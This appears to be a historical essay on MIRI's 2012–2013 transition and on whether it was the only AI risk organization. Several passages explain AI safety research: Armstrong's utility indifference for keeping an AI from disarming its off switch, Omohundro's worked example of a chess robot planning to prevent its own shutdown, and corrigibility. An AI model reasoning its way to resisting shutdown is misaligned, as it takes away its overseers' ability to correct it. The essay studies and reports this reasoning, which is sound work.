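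One reader wanted a breakdown of costs to show that the workshops were not a fundraiser for the Institute. The organizers' figures showed a loss of about $10,000 on each short workshop. A bed and meals cost about $115 a night, and a three-day workshop took four nights, which left $190 of each $650 fee, or about $4,600 from two dozen participants. But each workshop needed about five people working full time for over a month, most of them on $3,000 a month, so staff cost roughly $15,000. Salamon expected to raise prices.

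Still, the workshops helped the Institute in other ways. Participants could discuss careers in reducing existential risk, or talk to the Institute's people about where to give money. The staff were also working with Paul Christiano and others to plan SPARC, a summer camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. They hoped it would teach rationality and find "elite young math talent" for the Institute's research.

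EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* names Salamon, Galef, Smith and Critch as CFAR's founders. Salamon gave up her research fellowship at the Institute to become executive director, and Galef served as president. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser stayed at the Institute. CFAR ran five workshops in 2012, including SPARC and one for entrepreneurs. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser wrote that CFAR was now a separate charity "running entirely from its own funding".

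The Institute's stated reason for the split, in July 2012, was to concentrate on "Singularity research and outreach". CFAR was to teach a much wider public and test its methods with randomized trials. The two organizations stayed close. CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety in December 2016, and from 2018 CFAR and MIRI ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Salamon was an unpaid member of MIRI's board in 2024.

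CFAR later shrank. Open Philanthropy gave it a final $375,000 in February 2020, and CFAR suspended its workshops that June because of the pandemic. Longterm Wiki, a weak source, reports that it resumed them in 2025 on a reduced scale. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Center for Applied Rationality* describes CFAR as still running workshops, with Salamon as president.

### The sale of the Summit

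Singularity University taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies from a campus at a NASA site in California. Ray Kurzweil, a co-founder of the Summit, had also co-founded the university and was its chancellor. After about a year of negotiation, the two organizations announced the sale on December 6, 2012.

The Institute told its supporters that it would change its name to reduce confusion with Singularity University. In its press release, Singularity University (2012) said more directly that it was buying the "Singularity Institute" brand and the address singularity.org along with the conference. The Institute would help produce the Summit in some later years. Most of the money would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers rather than to daily operations.

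Neither side announced the price. ProPublica's summaries of the Institute's tax returns show zero for sales of assets in 2010 and 2011.

| Year | Sales of assets | Surplus for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $332,324 | $319,847 |
| 2013 | $365,806 | $1,020,290 |
| 2014 | −$129,329 | $180,058 |

The 2012 figure probably comes mostly from the Summit, the only valuable thing the Institute is known to have sold that year. Without it, the Institute would have ended the year about $12,500 short.

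The 2013 figure is harder to explain. It could be a second payment, perhaps linked to the web address, which Singularity University took over in the summer of 2013. But the loss in 2014 cannot be income from the Summit. By then MIRI must have been selling something that had fallen in value, such as donated investments or digital currency, and some of the 2013 money may have come from the same source. If the buyer paid everything within the two years, the price was at most about $700,000 and may have been closer to $330,000. The best sources for checking this are the accountant's reports for both years, which are linked from MIRI's website.

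Even the lower sum would have paid four researchers for a year at about Yudkowsky's 2011 salary.

Muehlhauser called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", comparing it to founders selling a startup, and gave Michael Vassar much of the credit. The sale succeeded in raising money. Singularity University planned to expand the conference to cover energy, medicine, biotechnology, entrepreneurship and design, but the October 2012 Summit was the last of the old series. In April 2013 Muehlhauser still counted co-producing the Summit among MIRI's activities, though one that needed little effort, and a MIRI web page still describes it as an annual event.

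### The new name

On January 30, 2013, the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) acknowledged that the name did not describe its work in detail, and called this an advantage. Its market research had found that researchers might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Researchers had also warned that an organization's work can change. University laboratories have general names for the same reasons, and the announcement's examples included the Stanford AI Laboratory.

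The old name had tied the Institute to a prediction that many scientists found eccentric. Muehlhauser had also said at the time of the sale that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The new name would have suited almost any computer science department, an advantage if MIRI wanted to hire mathematicians. MIRI could not get the domain miri.org, so it moved to intelligence.org in February.

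MIRI also put the new name into many of its older web pages, which can mislead anyone using them as evidence. The April 2012 progress report, for example, now has "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" in its title, although the Institute adopted that name nine months later.

### Who left

Of the four full-time employees the Institute had listed in early 2011, only Yudkowsky remained at the start of 2013. Salamon had gone to CFAR. Amy Willey Labenz had moved to Michigan, and the sale of the Summit had removed much of her job. Vassar had resigned from the staff but was still on the Board. The January 2013 newsletter puts his resignation "more than one year ago", earlier than the 2012 date in Timelines.

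Michael Anissimov, who had worked on the Institute's publicity since 2004 and was now its media director, left that January. Ioven Fables, hired in mid-2012 to help with operations, left in April because the Institute, as a research organization, no longer needed the post. The Institute had also hired two researchers in 2012, Kaj Sotala and Alex Altair.

### The strategy of April 2013

Muehlhauser spent part of the winter planning with the staff and more than twenty outside advisors. In April MIRI (2013) published the result, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. The institute had already gone from three activities to one, and it now narrowed the remaining one.

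| Activity | Plan for 2013 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Public outreach | Much less | More might add little, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige |
| Papers explaining known arguments | Very few | A book by Bostrom and a survey by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy would soon do this |
| Research on strategy, such as forecasting | A minority of the budget | Valuable, but very few people could do it well |
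| Friendly AI philosophy | Low priority | Nobody could yet state the problems precisely |
| Friendly AI mathematics | Top priority | Any mathematician with the right background could understand a clearly stated problem |

MIRI still did some strategy research. Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had spent most of the first three months of the year on the economics of an intelligence explosion. MIRI also hoped that the philosophical problems would become mathematical ones over time, as questions about information had through Claude Shannon's work.

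The November 2012 workshop had produced a new result in a week, so MIRI planned more workshops at about $5,000 each, most with four to eight people. The house in Santa Clara had cost three times that every month and produced little research. The workshops also let MIRI try out mathematicians before offering anyone a job.

Timothy Gowers, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, commented on the draft of the November result within hours of its publication. MIRI celebrated its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute with a party in San Francisco on April 11 (MIRI 2013).

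The plan's weak point is that several of its reasons are about what was easy to buy and easy to publish. A problem that attracts mathematicians may not be the one that matters most for the safety of real AI systems. Muehlhauser gave better reasons later that year in a conversation that Open Philanthropy published. He thought somebody had to start on the technical work because no one else would. He also thought that some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than just any AGI, could be answered only by trying to design a safe system.

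The plan changed what MIRI produced. In *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published roughly as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. He counted mainly what Yudkowsky regarded as Friendly AI research, and the earlier total was small.

### "Mission Accomplished"

In December 2012, Muehlhauser told supporters that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". By mission he meant building a movement. He argued that the Institute now had enough supporters that it could hire qualified researchers if it had the money.

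Eight donors put up the matching money for the Institute's winter 2012 fundraiser, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012). They included Mike Blume, who had left his doctorate to join the visiting fellows, and Mihály Bárász, who had just taken part in the November workshop. The drive was supposed to raise $115,000 by January 5, but by January 9 it had raised $93,000 and the Institute had extended the deadline to January 20. By April, MIRI was warning that it was short of money for new researchers and might not hire any that year.

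MIRI now says of its work as a whole that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". This does not strictly contradict Muehlhauser's verdict, because he was judging whether the Institute had enough supporters to start serious research. But his verdict depended on a guess about how much time was left. A few workshops a year make sense if AGI is many decades away. By 2017 MIRI's leaders thought it might come relatively soon, and they added a more engineering-heavy line of research to the mathematics.

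In its December 2012 newsletter, the Singularity Institute claimed to have argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. In its current account of its history, MIRI admits that this worry came later. In the same account, MIRI credits Yudkowsky's essays and the Summit with building the field between 2006 and 2012, but does not mention CFAR or the sale of the Summit.

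MIRI has also gone back to outreach. After the success of ChatGPT in 2023, it shifted much of its effort to explaining the danger to a broad audience, and in 2024 it began expanding its communications team. This suggests that it was too quick to leave outreach to the universities in 2013. But that does not mean MIRI should have kept the Summit, since few of its talks had been about the danger of AI.

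## Whether the Institute was the only AI risk organization

MIRI does not claim that the Institute was the only organization of its kind. Its website describes it as "among the first" to recognize superintelligence as the century's most important and potentially catastrophic event, and as the first organization to work on aligning it "as a technical problem". In May 2010, the Institute told prospective fellows in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* that "We aren't the only people tackling this", though it called the total "frighteningly small". One supporter, defending the call for fellows, went further and described everyone else in AI as "a dilettante on this question".

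The number of other AI risk organizations mattered because the Institute used it to recruit. In its call for recruits, the Institute argued that one more person could decide the outcome when so few were working on the problem. Donors also had a harder choice if a second organization was doing the same work.

To count here, an organization must meet four criteria. It must be a standing organization, not a single study or a person working alone. It must also have paid staff, do research on harm from advanced AI, and have that harm as its main subject. The Institute met all four only from about 2003, when it cancelled Flare, because until then its main aim was to build the AI.

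### Nanotechnology and the ethics of technology

In 1986, fourteen years before the Institute was founded, Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* described thinking machines and self-copying molecular machines as basic threats to life on Earth. Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in California the same year with Christine Peterson and James Bennett, but that organization worked on nanotechnology.

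Foresight Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 shows $79,091 spent on conferences and education, $44,036 on policy and $22,528 on prizes. All three programs concerned nanotechnology or emerging technology in general, rather than AI. Foresight had no employees that year. In 2012 it spent $150,780, about a ninth of what the Singularity Institute spent.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study the consequences of molecular manufacturing, not AI. Krakovna's slides from around 2014, *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, list it as "less active".

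The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the think tank that published Goertzel's essay on the "Scary Idea", comes a little closer to being an AI risk organization. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded it in 2004. It published outside writers on AI and many other subjects, especially the use of technology to improve human bodies and minds. These essays were useful, but they did not amount to a research program.

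The Lifeboat Foundation had the right ambition, to protect humanity from all existential risks, but very little money. It was filing tax returns by 2007 and took in about $50,000 in 2011, of which $29,800 went to its president, Eric Klien. Its listed accomplishments for 2010 included $4,000 of website design and $600 of educational videos. Krakovna judged its recent papers "few and irrelevant".

### The Future of Humanity Institute

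Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is a much stronger candidate. Bostrom founded it in November 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer on computing who had paid for a new school at the university to study the problems of the 21st century.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) easily meets the first two criteria. According to the comments on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, its budget was £203,665 in its first year and £263,113 in its second, though it spent only about half of the second year's budget. A commenter estimated its budget for the year to September 2009 at £462,000, or $711,000, by doubling the donations listed in its annual report, where they made up about half of the total. The Singularity Institute took in $628,000 in 2009. The two organizations were also about equally short of staff. For half of the period from 2008 to 2010, FHI's only research staff were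 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg.

Whether Oxford did research on harm from AI depends on the year. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalled that members had long discussed the danger and that it was among the risks that worried them most, but "it wasn't yet a core part of our academic research." Their first large project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg had spent much of his career at the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote about it affectionately, so he had no reason to play down its early work on AI.

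Its output supports what he said. Oxford listed three events that it organized between 2008 and 2010. Two were about drugs and other means of improving thinking, and none was about AI. Its 22 highlighted journal articles had 59 citations, 39 of them to a single paper on cognitive enhancement. The Institute's 15 papers from the same years had one citation in total. Bostrom blamed the spread of topics mostly on money. He told prospective donors that without enough private gifts, the staff had to seek academic grants and then do the less relevant work that the grants paid for.

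Some of Oxford's early work on AI was also the Institute's, such as Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and his talk at Oxford's 2008 conference on the same subject. However, Bostrom had written about the danger independently before the book or the Oxford institute existed. His 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" describes a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because someone gave it the goal of making paperclips.

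Oxford's focus began to change in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2010 Stuart Armstrong wrote a technical report, "Utility Indifference", on how to keep an AI from interfering with its own off switch.

Suppose the makers of an AI put explosives inside it, to use if it misbehaves. An AI that wants anything at all has a reason to disarm them first. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function U so that it does not care whether they go off:

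U′ = U, if the explosives do not go off

U′ = U − E(U | they go off) + E(U | they do not), if they go off

E(U | …) is the utility the AI expects in each case. If it expects 100 when it survives and 0 when it does not, the second line adds 100 to every outcome in which the explosives go off. It now expects 100 either way, so it gains nothing by disarming them. But it also gains nothing by keeping them in working order, and might break the switch by accident or build a successor without one. This is plainly research on controlling a superintelligence, and someone at Oxford was doing it by 2010.

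The Oxford institute soon made the shift official. In January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind and Bostrom's draft circulated among the participants. The Oxford institute hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. In 2012 its researchers published a paper on "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions. That same year, Karnofsky criticized the Institute for neglecting AIs that only give advice.

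AI was the Institute's main subject, but it still did not become Oxford's. By November 2012 the Oxford research team had grown to seven, its largest yet, and the staff wanted to expand into synthetic biology and surveillance as well as machine intelligence. In *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Armstrong guessed that with unrestricted money the researchers would probably spend more of their time on AI risk. Asked about similar organizations, he named the Singularity Institute, the group then forming in Cambridge, and some think tanks, but said none of them was really that similar.

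### Two late arrivals

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in the United States in 2011, with staff in several cities. According to its web page *New Paper*, GCRI grew from three people to ten in 2012, its first full year. Its first academic publications came at the end of that year, and two papers that journals accepted soon afterwards were about geoengineering and nuclear war. AI was within GCRI's remit, but it had not yet published research on the subject when the Singularity Institute changed its name. GCRI also compiled a directory of 117 organizations concerned with global catastrophes. Groups working on nuclear weapons or climate change could be included, so the total gives little indication of how many worked on AI.

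The Cambridge centre was newer still. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reported in June that the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn had formed the project. The founders listed AI first among possible dangers, followed by biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change. But the project, later the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had only one employee in September 2013 (Open Philanthropy, 2013). *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) reported that it had received an initial £60,000 from Tallinn and had still not begun its research programs. It therefore cannot count against the Institute's claim for any year before 2013.

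### People working without an organization

Some of the best work on AI risk came from individuals rather than organizations. Bill Hibbard, who had a university post in another field, published his proposal for machines that love people in 2001. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist with his own small company, spoke at the 2007 Summit.

Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) explains why an AI with a harmless goal could be dangerous. He argued that a robot whose only goal was to play good chess would, unless its designers took special care, resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these tendencies, because they follow from the goal. For example, the robot can't win games if it is switched off.

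Some illustrative numbers show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the robot wins ten games a day, could run for another year, and learns that its owner will switch it off tonight. It can spend today playing, which is worth ten wins, or spend today on a plan that has a 1% chance of preventing the shutdown. The plan is worth

0.01 × 3,650 = 36.5 wins

so the robot chooses the plan. The same reasoning leads it to protect its goal, since a future version that cared about something else would win fewer games.

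The argument depends on the robot caring about all its future games and being able to make plans about its owner. An ordinary chess program only looks for the best move in the current game and is as safe as a calculator. Omohundro's conclusion therefore applies to AIs with long-term goals and a broad understanding of the world, the kind the Institute worried about. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom developed the argument into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

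Shane Legg, the future co-founder of DeepMind, finished his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in Switzerland in 2008. Its main subject is how to define intelligence for any agent whatever, human or machine. With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he had proposed this measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes twenty has a weight of about a millionth. On this definition, an agent is intelligent if it does well across many environments. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because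 no general method finds the shortest program.

The definition does not mention what the rewards are for, so an agent can have a very high score and terrible goals. Legg recognized this danger and closed the thesis by arguing that even a small chance of such machines in the foreseeable future was enough reason to prepare early, since by the time they looked likely it would be too late to think the problem through. But the thesis was a theory of intelligence and did not include a theory of safety. A Canadian sister organization of the Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his work.

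More than a few people worked on machine ethics, and the field had its own symposium in 2005. Wallach and Allen (2009), in a blog post, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described their subject as "artificial moral agents and computational ethics". They had just published a book on it, *Moral Machines*. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson had built a program that advised health workers whose patients refused treatment. It learned from cases that ethicists had already decided, weighed the patient's independence against the harm of going untreated, and recommended either accepting the refusal or trying again to persuade the patient.

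Machine ethics was real research on making machines behave well, and it was ahead of the Institute's work in one respect, because it had produced working programs. But, as Shulman and Jonsson had pointed out, it concerned machines that people could correct, so there is good reason not to count it as research on harm from advanced AI. In a comment on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Muehlhauser wrote that *Creating Friendly AI* was far ahead of anything in machine ethics in 2001. That is probably true, but the field had hardly begun by then.

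### The AAAI panel

The most prestigious group to consider the question was a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. AAAI president Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned a study of long-term AI futures in 2008 and ran it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. None of the 25 worked for the Institute or for Bostrom.

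After several months of discussion by email and phone, they met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for altering genes, and the organizers liked the association but did not think the situations were alike. The biologists had needed to deal urgently with a sudden advance and had paused some experiments, while AI had been progressing smoothly and somewhat more slowly than its researchers had hoped.

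One subgroup reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. In August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and thought technical work would show how likely one was.

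Two other subgroups looked at nearer-term problems. They discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people might respond to machines that simulate feelings. They also warned that criminals and hostile governments could use AI to make malicious software that studies its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. They knew of no such case in 2009 and recommended research before one appeared. This was good advice, and attackers now use AI.

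The interim report gives little argument for its conclusion about loss of control, and Yudkowsky complained of this when LessWrong readers asked him about it. He respected Horvitz, but he regarded the panel as "eminent scientists from outside the field that I work in" and saw no evidence that they had made more than a snap judgment. Calling it a snap judgment goes a little too far, since the subgroup had read the earlier literature and asked for more research. But the report recommended explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, and did not give the reasons itself.

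Selman's later account suggests that the members' mood mattered a good deal. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a slide presentation from about five years afterwards, he recalled that they saw no great urgency and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. By the time of the presentation, he wrote, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. That progress is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it does not bear on whether it would be controllable, which was the Institute's main concern.

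The panel was a study, not a standing organization, but *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the long-running project of that name as its successor. The panel weakens the idea that the Institute alone had thought of the problem. It also supports a more modest version of the claim, because the leading AI researchers who examined the possibility of losing control of AI mostly decided that the public needed reassurance.

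### When the claim holds

The table gives the year in which each organization met each criterion. A dash means that the answer is unclear.

| Organization | Standing organization | Paid staff | Research on harm from advanced AI | Harm from AI as main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | By 2002 | 2001 | About 2003 |
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Yes, but no employees in 2013 | No program | No |
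| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | – | No program | No |
| IEET | 2004 | – | Essays only | No |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | By 2006 | By 2010, with dedicated staff from 2011 | No, but a major subject from about 2011 |
| Lifeboat Foundation | By 2007 | President only | Little or none | No |
| GCRI | 2011 | – | Not by January 2013 | No |
| Cambridge centre | 2012 | By 2013 | Not by January 2013 | No |

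If all four criteria apply, the Institute was the only such organization from about 2003 until it changed its name in January 2013. Without the last criterion, any standing organization with paid staff and research on the danger counts, and the Institute was the only one from 2001 until about 2010, after which Oxford was doing the same kind of work. On the loosest definition, which counts any organization whose paid staff took the danger seriously, the Institute was no longer the only one from November 2005.

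The claim that the Institute was the only AI risk organization holds under every definition only from about 2003 to late 2005, when the Institute consisted of Yudkowsky and very few others.

The last criterion excludes Oxford for spending time on other subjects, but the Institute did that too. The Summit, the Sequences and the visiting fellows took up much of its effort, and little of the Summit was about the danger of AI. The Institute could reply that all this brought in people and money for its real purpose, but Oxford could say much the same of its grants for research on human enhancement. It is still fair to call the Institute the only specialist, because its stated purpose was always AI, while Oxford's was the future of humanity in general. That does not make it the only organization working on the problem in 2011 or 2012.

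Independence is another possible dividing line. Someone close to the Institute once wrote that it appeared to be the world's leading transhumanist organization. When a reader objected that this ignored Oxford, the writer replied that the claim had meant "independent organizations, not university branches" and offered to correct the wording. Independence did affect the Institute's work, since it had no faculty or grant committee to satisfy and could publish a Harry Potter story. But university departments that studied AI risk should still be counted.

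MIRI's own wording is more defensible than its supporters'. *Creating Friendly AI* came out four years before the Oxford institute opened, and no other organization had published anything like it. The phrase "as a technical problem" is more debatable. The Institute was first by about nine years if the phrase means a design for an AI's goals in ordinary prose, but its lead was much shorter if it means mathematics. De Blanc's theorem about expected utility, which the Institute supported, came out in 2009, and Armstrong's report followed in 2010.

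### Shared people and joint work

Counting organizations becomes less useful after 2006, because the Institute and Oxford shared so many people and projects. Overcoming Bias, where the Sequences first appeared, began as an Oxford project, and Hanson was an unpaid research associate at Oxford. Oxford also co-sponsored LessWrong, and both organizations took credit for it. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* gives the Institute all the credit because Yudkowsky largely created the site, but the Institute found its first readers through Oxford's blog.

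The Institute's research also overlapped with Oxford's. In 2011, before Oxford hired Dewey, the Institute published his paper on how an AI could learn what to value. Armstrong of Oxford and Sotala of the Institute wrote a paper together on AI predictions. Armstrong also wrote *Corrigibility* (2015) with Yudkowsky, Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI. *Corrigibility* tries to describe an AI that lets people correct it. One starting point was Armstrong's method for making an AI indifferent to its off switch, and it explains why indifference alone is not enough.

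The Cambridge centre grew out of the same circle. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had managed the Oxford institute, and Tallinn was already a major donor to the Institute when he funded the centre's start. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said that the Institute had been the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that pointing out the problem was by far its most important contribution. The Institute thus helped create one of the organizations that joined it in working on AI risk.

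Muehlhauser regarded the overlap as a sensible division of labour. Oxford could provide academic credibility and peer-reviewed papers, and the Institute could do work that a university would find strange. He added that he knew of no other philosophy institute that had published so much important work so quickly. A reader suggested handing the Institute's general research on existential risk to Oxford as well, leaving Friendly AI theory in California. The two never merged, and the Institute's successor has outlasted the Oxford institute. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how the Oxford institute closed in April 2024 after a long conflict with the university's philosophy faculty.
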